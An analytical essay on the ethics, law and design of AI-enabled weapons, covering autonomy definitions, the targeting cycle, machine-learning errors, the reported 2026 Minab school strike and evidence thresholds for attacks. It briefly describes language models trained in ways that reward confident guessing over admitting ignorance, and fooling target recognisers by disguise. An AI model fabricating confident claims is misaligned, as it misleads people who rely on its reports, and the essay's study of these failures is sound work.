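# Fog of war, human morals and ethics as constraints on the design of AI-enabled weapons

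## AI in weapons and the rules that bind those who use them

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or the targeting software that feeds it, that uses machine learning to help detect, identify, choose or strike a target. Machine learning software learns patterns from examples, such as thousands of images of tanks, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The people who use these weapons are usually unsure where their own forces are, what the enemy is doing, which figures on a screen are civilians and what will happen in the next hour. Soldiers call this uncertainty the fog of war. The users are still morally and legally responsible for whom they kill. AI changes what they can know and how fast they have to act on it, and a designer has to work out what a weapon must be like for people to use it responsibly with incomplete information.

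### Three kinds of system

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay in the ethics of war, deliberately defines AI-enabled weapons broadly. It includes systems that only recognise objects or give advice, because what a machine shows people early in the targeting process shapes their later decision to fire. One example is automatic target recognition, which picks out likely targets in a drone's sensor data and is already routine on attack drones in Ukraine. A typical strike there still takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to strike, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

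An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar. It fires on those that fit criteria the crew set beforehand, because a fast missile leaves the crew only seconds to react. Phalanx has done this for decades without machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without containing AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts even landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines autonomous weapons similarly but does not apply to mines.

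A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the formal decision. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find targets in it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare these systems with autonomous weapons by how a mistake leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system hurts no one unless a person believes the output and acts on it.

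That distinction is less clear in practice because soldiers can set up the same equipment in different ways. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has picked, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun take this to mean that the configuration, the rules of engagement and the chain of command can decide which kind of system it is at a given time. A United Nations expert group took a different approach in September 2026. Its chair recorded that the group's working definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under that definition, a Patriot seems to count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator decides whether to fire.

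The CSIS analysts want the definition to cover the software that commands drones as well as the drones themselves. Such software already fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to hundreds of drones, and the analysts expect it soon to do so without an operator in between. States have also disagreed over single words. Early in 2026, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded some states' fear that the definition would cover fewer weapons if it required a weapon to "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the text any further.

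The label "autonomous weapon" matters because certain duties depend on it. Under the Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must do so again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt group such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The directive covers only weapon systems, which on the usual reading excludes targeting software that only advises. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that an update would be enough, while granting that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Designers would be safer ignoring the label and asking what the system can do in each of its modes.

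### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle that runs from a commander's aim to an assessment of the result. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases. To see how the phases work, suppose an enemy is shelling a port.

In the first phase, a commander decides the purpose of the attacks, which in this case is to stop the shelling. AI plays little part at this point, though wargames and forecasts that use AI may influence the decision.

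In the second phase, the staff look for targets that would serve the aim, check what they are, rank them and match each to a weapon. For the port, the targets might be guns, an ammunition store and the radio post that directs the fire. AI is already used in this phase. Software can nominate a person as a target because their pattern of life resembles that of people already under suspicion. One American company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition. The same tools might also protect people, for instance by mapping power and water systems and improving estimates of the civilian harm a strike would do.

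The third phase is the mission itself. A person or machine has to find the target again, track it and strike it, and by then the gun may have moved or a family may have taken shelter beside it. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. Autonomous weapons work only in this phase. People decide in advance what kind of target the weapon may attack, such as guns of a certain type in a certain valley, and the weapon selects the individual targets.

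In the fourth phase analysts assess the damage, increasingly with AI to help them, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

In real operations, the phases overlap and run backwards, and part of the decision can fall outside the cycle. An engineer who decides at the design stage how the software will recognise a gun has made part of a targeting decision, perhaps years before anyone fires. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) also places the main use of decision-support AI before the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluating attacks, so a debate about only the moment of firing will miss most of it.

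### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the sequence of sensing, deciding and firing. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until a person acts, and on the loop if the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can step in after activation, the human is out of the loop. A Patriot operator is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop when supervising auto-fire. If a drone loses its radio link and goes on to choose and attack a target, its crew is out of the loop.

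Almost all autonomous weapons in service have a human supervisor who can intervene, according to the ICRC. Many are fixed in place, and armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC worries that this restraint is weakening as militaries develop swarms and offensive weapons and widen the range of targets.

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and that phrase did not appear in it even before the 2023 revision, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. The directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation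 of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so an operator who releases a missile against any tank of a given model in a valley has left the choice of target to the weapon.

These labels describe where a person stands in the sequence, but not what that person knows or how many seconds they have to think. This is one reason many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" instead.

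### How widely armed forces use these systems

In the 2026 Iran war, American forces using Maven attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a White House tally of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. US Central Command has stressed that humans made the final targeting decisions, though authorities are examining whether AI played a part in the strike on a school in Minab. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian forces use hundreds of thousands of them a month, connected by battlefield software called Delta. It is less clear how many of the drones in that war are autonomous. An expert told Good Morning America (2026) that Russia has used lethal autonomous weapons there. CSIS analysts write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, yet they later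 describe Russia as fielding "fully autonomous" systems. These statements are compatible only if a drone can choose and attack a target without being able to plan and fly its whole mission unaided, so whether autonomous weapons have been used in Ukraine depends on how they are defined. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend targets such as buildings, and another, Lavender, that marked some 37,000 people as linked to Hamas. +972 Magazine reported that officers routinely accepted the deaths of 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected militant in strikes that Lavender assisted. The military denies this and says it assesses every strike to limit civilian harm. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the work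 now has deadlines.

### What the law requires, and what morality adds

The ICRC notes that the law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to AI as it does to every other means of fighting. The three rules most central to this debate appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction** (Articles 48 and 51). Attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action.
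- **Proportionality** (Article 51). Do not attack even a military target if the civilian harm one expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage one expects. The treaty gives no ratio, and the test looks to what the attacker could expect beforehand.
- **Precautions in attack** (Article 57). Do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

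The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The ICRC treats the core of these rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in the ICRC's view this is always a human and never a machine, because a human decides to launch the weapon. Users of autonomous weapons do not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore concludes that, when they activate the weapon, they must judge the lawfulness of every strike it could make throughout the area and period in which it is active. Nobody can do that without tight limits on both the weapon and its surroundings. The argument assumes that an attack begins at activation, and the ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ. Still, a state that rejects this assumption has to explain when else a human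 could make the assessment, since the weapon acts without human involvement after activation.

A lawful attack may still be wrong. The law of war binds both sides equally, so a soldier who follows the rules while fighting for an aggressor commits no war crime by killing enemy soldiers, but many philosophers think this soldier still does wrong. Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about such questions, covers when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how people may fight once in it (*jus in bello*). *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* adds a third part, the ethics of preparing for war (*jus ante bellum*), which would require a state to test an AI-enabled weapon rigorously before deploying it and to avoid alarming rivals into deploying untested ones.

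The law sets a minimum for designers. Even if a weapon passes legal review, there may be circumstances in which a decent commander should refuse to use it.

### Commander and operator

The commander authorises force and sets its limits, and the operator runs the system within them. In the case of the port, the commander states the aim, names the kinds of target, the area and the hours, decides how much risk of a wrong strike to accept for that aim, and says when to stop. The operator activates the weapon, watches it and halts it if something looks wrong. An operator may see a track clearly on the screen but not know that friendly aircraft are due back in ten minutes or that a ceasefire is close.

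How much risk to accept is the hardest of these choices to hand over to engineers. The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging. Tests can estimate how often a system mistakes a truck for a gun, but they cannot determine how many such mistakes are acceptable for the sake of the port.

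Commanders therefore need to be able to set limits on time, area and type of target that the weapon obeys. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within its limits, the directive requires it to break off or ask the operator. The directive also requires an interface that shows which actions the person performs and which the system performs, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. A system that can move between advising and firing should show which of the two it is doing, and the commander should control the switch. However, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition.

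## What is uncertain in battle, and what AI changes

The best-known account of uncertainty in war comes from *On War*, by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. The book was published in 1832, after his death. In Book 1, chapter 3, Clausewitz writes that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends are "wrapped in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". The chapter is about what makes a good commander, and he uses the fog to explain why a commander needs judgment as well as courage. He thought more information does not always help, because reports arrive gradually during an operation and each one can cast doubt on a decision already made. In Book 2, chapter 2, he compares unreliable information to a twilight that, like fog or moonlight, makes things look bigger and stranger than they are.

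The earliest known use of the phrase "fog of war" is in an 1836 poem about the Battle of Bunker Hill. Clausewitz never used it. In 1896 a British officer, Lonsdale Hale, defined it for soldiers as a commander's ignorance of the real strength and position of both enemies and friends. People now use it more broadly.

In Book 1, chapter 7, Clausewitz describes friction as the build-up of small difficulties that makes a simple plan hard to carry out. A wet road delays the guns, a messenger gets lost, or a tired officer misreads an order. Even a commander who knew everything would face friction. Friction and fog overlap, since a correct report that arrives late leaves the commander uncertain, and in chapter 8 Clausewitz groups unreliable intelligence with other difficulties under a "general friction". The difference still matters to a designer because better sensors and models can reduce the fog,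 but much of the friction in a modern headquarters lies in the links between databases, radios and offices.

### Which uncertainties better sensors and models reduce

Suppose again that an enemy is shelling a port and the defenders want to destroy the guns.

Technology helps most with missing information. A radar that traces shells back to their origin may find guns that nobody had located, and recognition software can search hours of drone footage that no analyst has time to watch. But sensors detect little inside buildings, and they can produce more information than a staff can read. A US Army field manual on command counted too much information as a kind of fog.

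Stale information was correct when someone recorded it. For example, a gun seen at a crossroads in the morning may have moved by the afternoon. New sensors help only if someone points them at the crossroads again and the result replaces the old entry. Software could do much of this work by comparing new images with old ones and flagging what has changed.

Ambiguous information fits more than one explanation. If a thermal camera shows four people carrying a long object into a shed, they could be a mortar crew or a family with a drainpipe. A sharper image or a second angle will often show what the object is, but less often whether the people are lawful targets, because that depends on what they are doing and why.

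Some information is false because the enemy planted it. A wooden gun or a radio transmitting from an empty house can draw fire away from the real battery, perhaps on to civilians. Using more kinds of sensor makes deception harder, since a decoy then has to look right, give off heat and transmit. Better AI models are a less dependable defence because the enemy adapts to whatever cues the model uses. If a whole army uses the same model, a trick that works against one unit may work against the others.

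The enemy's intentions are even harder to know. The gun crew may not have decided yet whether to keep firing, withdraw or surrender. Models can extrapolate from past behaviour, which works reasonably well for routines such as resupply. They are bad at predicting surprises, because an enemy that knows it is being studied has a reason to break its habits.

A commander is also unsure what the attack will do. Engineers can predict fairly well how far blast and fragments will carry. It is much harder to predict whether destroying the ammunition store will end the shelling or provoke reprisals against a nearby village, and better models help little with that.

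Finally, a commander may know everything about the guns, the port and the family living beside the battery and still be unsure how much danger to the family is acceptable, which no sensor can measure. A model trained on past decisions might predict what the commander would choose, but the fact that officers usually accept a certain risk is not a reason to think they should.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

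*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, *International Security*, 2022) argues that AI makes people more important in war. It treats machine learning as a way to make prediction cheaper, where "prediction" means using available information to fill in missing information. Labelling a shape in an image as a gun is therefore a prediction, even though it concerns the present. A decision also needs data to predict from, judgment about which outcomes are worth having, and an action. When one ingredient of a task becomes cheaper, the ingredients used with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. By this argument, cheaper prediction raises the value of good data and human judgment.

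From this they work out where automation suits war. AI can take over tasks with plentiful data and settled aims, which in armed forces are mostly administrative. Where the data are good but the aims are hard to state, people and machines have to share the work. The dangerous case, which they call premature automation, is when the aim is clear enough to write into software but the data do not match the battlefield. They also expect enemies to attack data and judgment directly, because both will have become more valuable.

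Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable, but it does not follow that armies will supply more of it. A staff that receives fifty recommended targets instead of five needs ten times as much judgment, unless it gives each target a tenth as much. It can also write its judgment down in advance, as a confidence threshold or a limit on civilian deaths, and have software apply the rule to every case. Since 2022, language models have also been able to draft and rank courses of action, which is part of the decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people.

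They could reply that a person still chose the rule, or the aims behind the ranking. That is true, but it does not help the family beside the battery if nobody checked the rule against their case. The argument seems sound as an account of what armies need but much weaker as a forecast of what they will do. The reported haste before the Minab strike, described below, is evidence against that forecast.

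### Errors that machine learning adds

A model works well on data that resemble its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. Snow, a new camera, a repainted vehicle or the passage of time can cause one. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, measured such shifts with satellite images that a model had to sort into 62 kinds of building and land use, including schools and military facilities. The model was right about 60 per cent of the time on images from the same years as its training data. On images from later years, it was right about 53 per cent of the time overall and about 32 per cent of the time in Africa, where it did worst.

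A shift would do less damage if a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Calibration is the match between the two. A model is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(label is correct | stated confidence is *p*) = *p*.

Of 100 objects labelled "missile launcher" with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should turn out to be launchers. To measure how far a model falls short, engineers sort its outputs into groups of similar confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps:

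calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were usually overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of the scores corrected most of the problem. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested such corrections under distribution shift. Calibration got worse as the images moved further from the training data, and the rescaling no longer repaired it. Combinations of several separately trained models stayed better calibrated. A recogniser can therefore pass a calibration test on images like its training data and still be badly overconfident in the field.

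In December 2021, Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental target-recognition program. The program had learned from images of a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was about 90 per cent. An officer who relied on that figure for 100 detections would have expected about 10 mistakes and got about 75. Simpson blamed the training data. This is one general's account of one experiment, in round numbers, so it shows that this kind of failure happens but not how common it is.

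Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data on Maven, the American targeting system, that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognition models have improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's current performance. The fall in bad weather is more instructive, because an attacker cannot choose the weather for long. More recent evidence is thinner. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone quotes, estimated in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This estimate reflects one developer's experience and not a controlled test, but it comes from a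 current war.

An enemy can deliberately exploit the same weakness through deception. A classifier relies on statistical patterns that may have little to do with what a person would notice, so an enemy who knows or guesses the patterns can alter an object until the label changes, sometimes in ways that would not fool a human. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) describes eight US Marines who tried to approach a detection system that engineers had spent days training on people walking. All eight reached it undetected by moving or disguising themselves in ways absent from the training data. Deception can also endanger civilians if the enemy makes something harmless resemble a target to the model.

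Language models add false statements in fluent prose. They produce likely continuations of a text, so they can write a plausible sentence about a ship's course without any radar track to support it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training methods and tests reward models for guessing rather than admitting ignorance. This is a problem in intelligence work because a written report looks finished. A summary can also drop the word "possibly" from the original report, so that a later document presents a doubtful sighting as fact. CNN reported in September 2026 on a near miss over a false, AI-written report about a Chinese ship. Readers of such reports need to be able to trace each statement to the observation that supports it, and to treat any statement without one as no evidence.

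### The strike on the school at Minab

AI can contribute to a wrongful strike without misrecognising anything. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while pupils waited for their parents to collect them. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons experts identified a missile filmed at the site as a Tomahawk, which only the United States used in that war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", and the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

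The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard. AP (2026) found that it was fenced off and became a school more than a decade before the strike. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school also had a website.

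*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on a Bloomberg investigation that September, reports that American intelligence databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators, relying on press reports, wrote that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Other reviewers looked at the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. An American official told AP that the people who developed the targets did not know that the building was a school. This was the kind of friction Clausewitz described, and it added to the fog of war by keeping a colleague's finding from the targeting staff.

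Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed to be re-verified, and that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon office that was updating the military's no-strike lists of protected places, told AP that people there knew the lists were out of date. The updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Even so, the school appeared on lists of "verified" targets, Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Hegseth released in July (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

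The most detailed account of what Maven did comes from Bloomberg, which cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As relayed in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the site entered the process with its old label, and Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Proposed target lists took minutes to prepare, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Officials also told Bloomberg that Trump's demand in the last days of February for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for compiling targets. Nobody in this account says Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

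An attacker who knew that the building was a school still could not have known from any record, however up to date, how many children were inside, because parents were collecting them that morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab telephoned parents to fetch their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. One father collected his ten-year-old son and was at the supermarket ten minutes later when he heard the explosions.

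Counts of the dead differ, mainly because they come from different bodies at different times:

| Who counted | Deaths | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a London research group, as reported by AP | 157 to 168 | 157 named, including 123 children aged 13 or under |
| UN fact-finding mission, as reported by EconoTimes | 157 | including 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, as reported by Shalev | 156 | including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers |
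| Iranian state media, as reported by AP | 168 | early total |

Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a higher figure of at least 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated it in March, and the 25 senators were still using it in July. The named list is the best evidence. It matches the UN mission's total and differs from the prosecutor's by one, so the true figure is probably close to 157.

The Pentagon has not published its review. Investigators reportedly submitted it in April, and senior officials were still going over it in the summer. In October Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, and in November the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Public accounts of its contents therefore come from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software, their superiors or the cuts.

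The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Accounts differ over which crime the mission named. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Shalev quotes the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Neither finding depends on AI having played a part.

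People disagree most about AI's role. In March, *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reported that the inquiry was considering human error, AI-assisted targeting or both, and that officials thought AI an unlikely cause. Bloomberg's sources gave AI a larger role in September. A narrower dispute concerns Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir had built into Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing targets. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision. He was giving an opinion and had no published findings to go on.

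These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An old database entry was enough to make the school eligible as a target, with or without AI, and officers using paper maps have made the same kind of mistake. Maven reportedly turned that entry into a recommendation quickly, along with a great many others. It is unknown whether a slower staff would have caught the error. Previous reviewers had more time and failed to correct the database, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough. But the warnings about old data were on the system, and an officer with an hour to consider a target is more likely to act on a warning than one with a few minutes.

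AI might also have prevented the strike. Image-comparison software could have flagged the new walls and the playground years earlier, and a language model with access to the analysts' notes could have searched them for remarks about sites on the target list. The Decoder points out that AI is supposed to close these gaps in the American targeting system.

Representative Thomas Massie, who introduced an article of impeachment against Hegseth over the strike in November, told reporters that "there's no fog of war on the first day". He had a point, because the attacker chose the date and the building was not moving. The uncertainty at Minab came from information that was years out of date, and it had little to do with the confusion of combat. Senior officials reportedly went ahead despite warnings about the information's age.

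### Dates, confidence and refusal

A designer can do something about each of these failures. The simplest measure is to date every record. A building's record should show when someone last checked what people use it for, separately from when someone last edited its coordinates, since a recent edit can make an old judgment look fresh. "Verified" should never appear without the date and the evidence. How long a check remains good depends on the target, from a few minutes for a mobile gun to perhaps some weeks for a barracks. If a note in any connected database contradicts the record, the system should attach the note to the target and put the target on hold until somebody resolves the conflict.

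The reports about Minab suggest that warnings alone are not enough. When a target's record expires, the software should take the target off the list until a named person has rechecked it or written down why the strike should go ahead without a check. The software should not let anyone dismiss these warnings for a whole list at once. Rechecking takes time and surveillance flights, and it would shorten the list on a day with a thousand targets. A commander may still decide that speed is worth the risk, but will have to do so openly and for each target separately.

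An AI-enabled weapon should give separate probabilities that a building stands at certain coordinates, that it is of a certain type and that soldiers are using it now, because a single score does not show which of these is weak. At Minab, a model could have identified the building with near certainty and still had no current evidence about its use. Engineers should check the scores against recent data from the place where the weapon will operate. If there are no such data, the screen should display "untested here" instead of a percentage.

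The system also has to be able to decline to identify a target. Engineers can measure how far an image lies from the training data, or run several models and see whether they disagree. If the distance or disagreement exceeds a set limit, a decision-support system should withhold its label and send the case to an analyst, and an autonomous weapon should break off or ask the operator. But an enemy can trigger refusals with smoke or odd paint, and a ship may be lost if its gun does not fire at an unfamiliar missile, so the limit has to differ between missile defence and attacks on buildings. Checking for unfamiliar images would probably not have saved the school, because a satellite image of a walled compound in southern Iran is an ordinary input. For targets like that one, the system has to refuse when the record is too old.

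## How sure an attacker must be

If a weapon can hold fire when the identification of a target is uncertain, someone must decide how much certainty is required to attack. States have never agreed on a numerical threshold for human soldiers. Software makes the question harder to avoid, because a program that recommends targets compares a score with a cut-off, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

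### Fact, evidence and belief

Suppose a drone is watching the guns that shell the port. At dawn a man in an enemy gunner's coat walks up to them and starts lifting crates. The officer in charge orders a strike that kills the man. He was a farmer looking for firewood, and he had taken the coat from a dead soldier because he was cold.

The man was a farmer, but the evidence strongly suggested he was a fighter, and the officer sincerely believed it. In the terms that *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022) borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the strike was wrong in the fact-relative sense, because the farmer had done nothing to lose his right to life. It was permissible in the evidence-relative sense, because it would have been right if the facts had been as the evidence suggested. An officer who assumes without evidence that every man in the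 valley is a gunner has no grounds for a strike, even if the next man he shoots happens to be one.

Chapa judges the person who decided in the evidence-relative sense and counts the harm in the fact-relative sense. An officer cannot see all the facts, so a rule that depended only on them could not guide the decision. But if the rule depended only on the evidence, an army could excuse its mistakes by not looking for more. Chapa argues that better evidence brings the two judgments closer together, so armed forces have a moral duty to improve what their commanders can know.

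### The legal rules on doubt

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify their targets and sets rules for any doubt that remains. Under Article 50(1), they must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

Neither rule specifies how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace this to the conference that drafted the protocol in the 1970s. Australia wanted the presumption to last until someone had established the person's status. Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both proposals and left the level of doubt open. States and experts have since filled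 the gap in different ways, which Schmitt and Schauss and Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* describe:

| Source | Doubt that rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands and Spain | Any doubt |
| Britain and France | Substantial doubt, though the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops |
| ICRC | Depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do |
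| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | Enough to make a reasonable attacker hold back |
| US policy of 2013 on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | Anything short of "near certainty" |

The American policy was stricter than the law required. Courts have used the standard of a reasonable attacker or commander. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) recounts the judges' ruling that an attacker may target a person only when it is reasonable, given the circumstances and the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

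A court applying this standard must ignore hindsight. The best-known authority for this is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He had his men burn the region's towns and drive out the inhabitants because he feared that Soviet troops would pursue him, but they never did. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge because of how the situation had appeared to him at the time, though it convicted him of other crimes. The ruling protects commanders who make honest mistakes, but it concerned the destruction of property and offers little help on how much evidence an attacker needs before killing someone.

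In July 2023, the United States revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual's previous position was that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the revision also added examples of precautions for verifying targets. Commanders may still attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target.

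Some military lawyers disliked the change. One objected, in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, that advisers would now have to tell commanders to presume that a target was a civilian but couldn't tell them how much certainty overcomes the presumption. *The Civilian Presumption’s Durability*, also in Articles of War, points out that the revised manual disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". The article also suggests that in very fast fighting the presumption could become so weak that it is hardly a presumption.

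None of these rules gives a percentage. A human commander can work with words such as "reasonable" and "substantial", but the designer of a target recogniser has to turn them into a number or leave someone else to do so.

### A simple threshold

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the person is a lawful target. Suppose a rightful strike does an amount of good *b*, a wrongful killing does an amount of harm *h*, and holding fire counts as zero. Leaving aside harm to bystanders, which the rule of proportionality covers, the expected value of attacking is

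p × b − (1 − p) × h

Attacking is better than holding fire when this is above zero, which means when

p > h / (h + b)

If a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a rightful strike is good, then *h* = 9*b* and *p* must exceed 0.9. If it is 99 times as bad, *p* must exceed 0.99.

Schmitt and Schauss reach a similar inequality by balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns, as they think the law does. Their inequality also accounts for the chance that a death will not have the effect the attacker wants. If the enemy can quickly replace a dead gunner, so that killing him achieves only half of what the attacker hoped for, the good falls to *b*/2. With *h* = 9*b*, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

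They offer the formula as a way of thinking and warn against applying it mechanically, since nobody can measure the value of an attack's effects. That is sensible advice for a commander considering one target. It is harder to follow in software, because every cut-off implies a ratio of harm to good, even if the designers never chose it or discussed whether they agree with it. For example, a system that recommends strikes whenever *p* is above 0.8 treats a wrongful killing as only four times as bad as a rightful strike is good.

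### When to look again

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking. Often an attacker can also wait and look again. Suppose a second look would settle whether the person is a fighter, but waiting would lose a fraction *q* of the strike's benefit, because the gunner may leave or may go on firing in the meantime. Waiting is then worth p × (1 − q) × b, since the attacker strikes only if the person turns out to be a fighter. This is better than attacking now when

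q < ((1 − p) / p) × (h / b)

Take *h* = 9*b* again and suppose that *p* is 0.95, comfortably above the threshold. Waiting is still better if it would lose less than about 47 per cent of the benefit. Even at *p* = 0.99, waiting is better if it would lose less than about 9 per cent.

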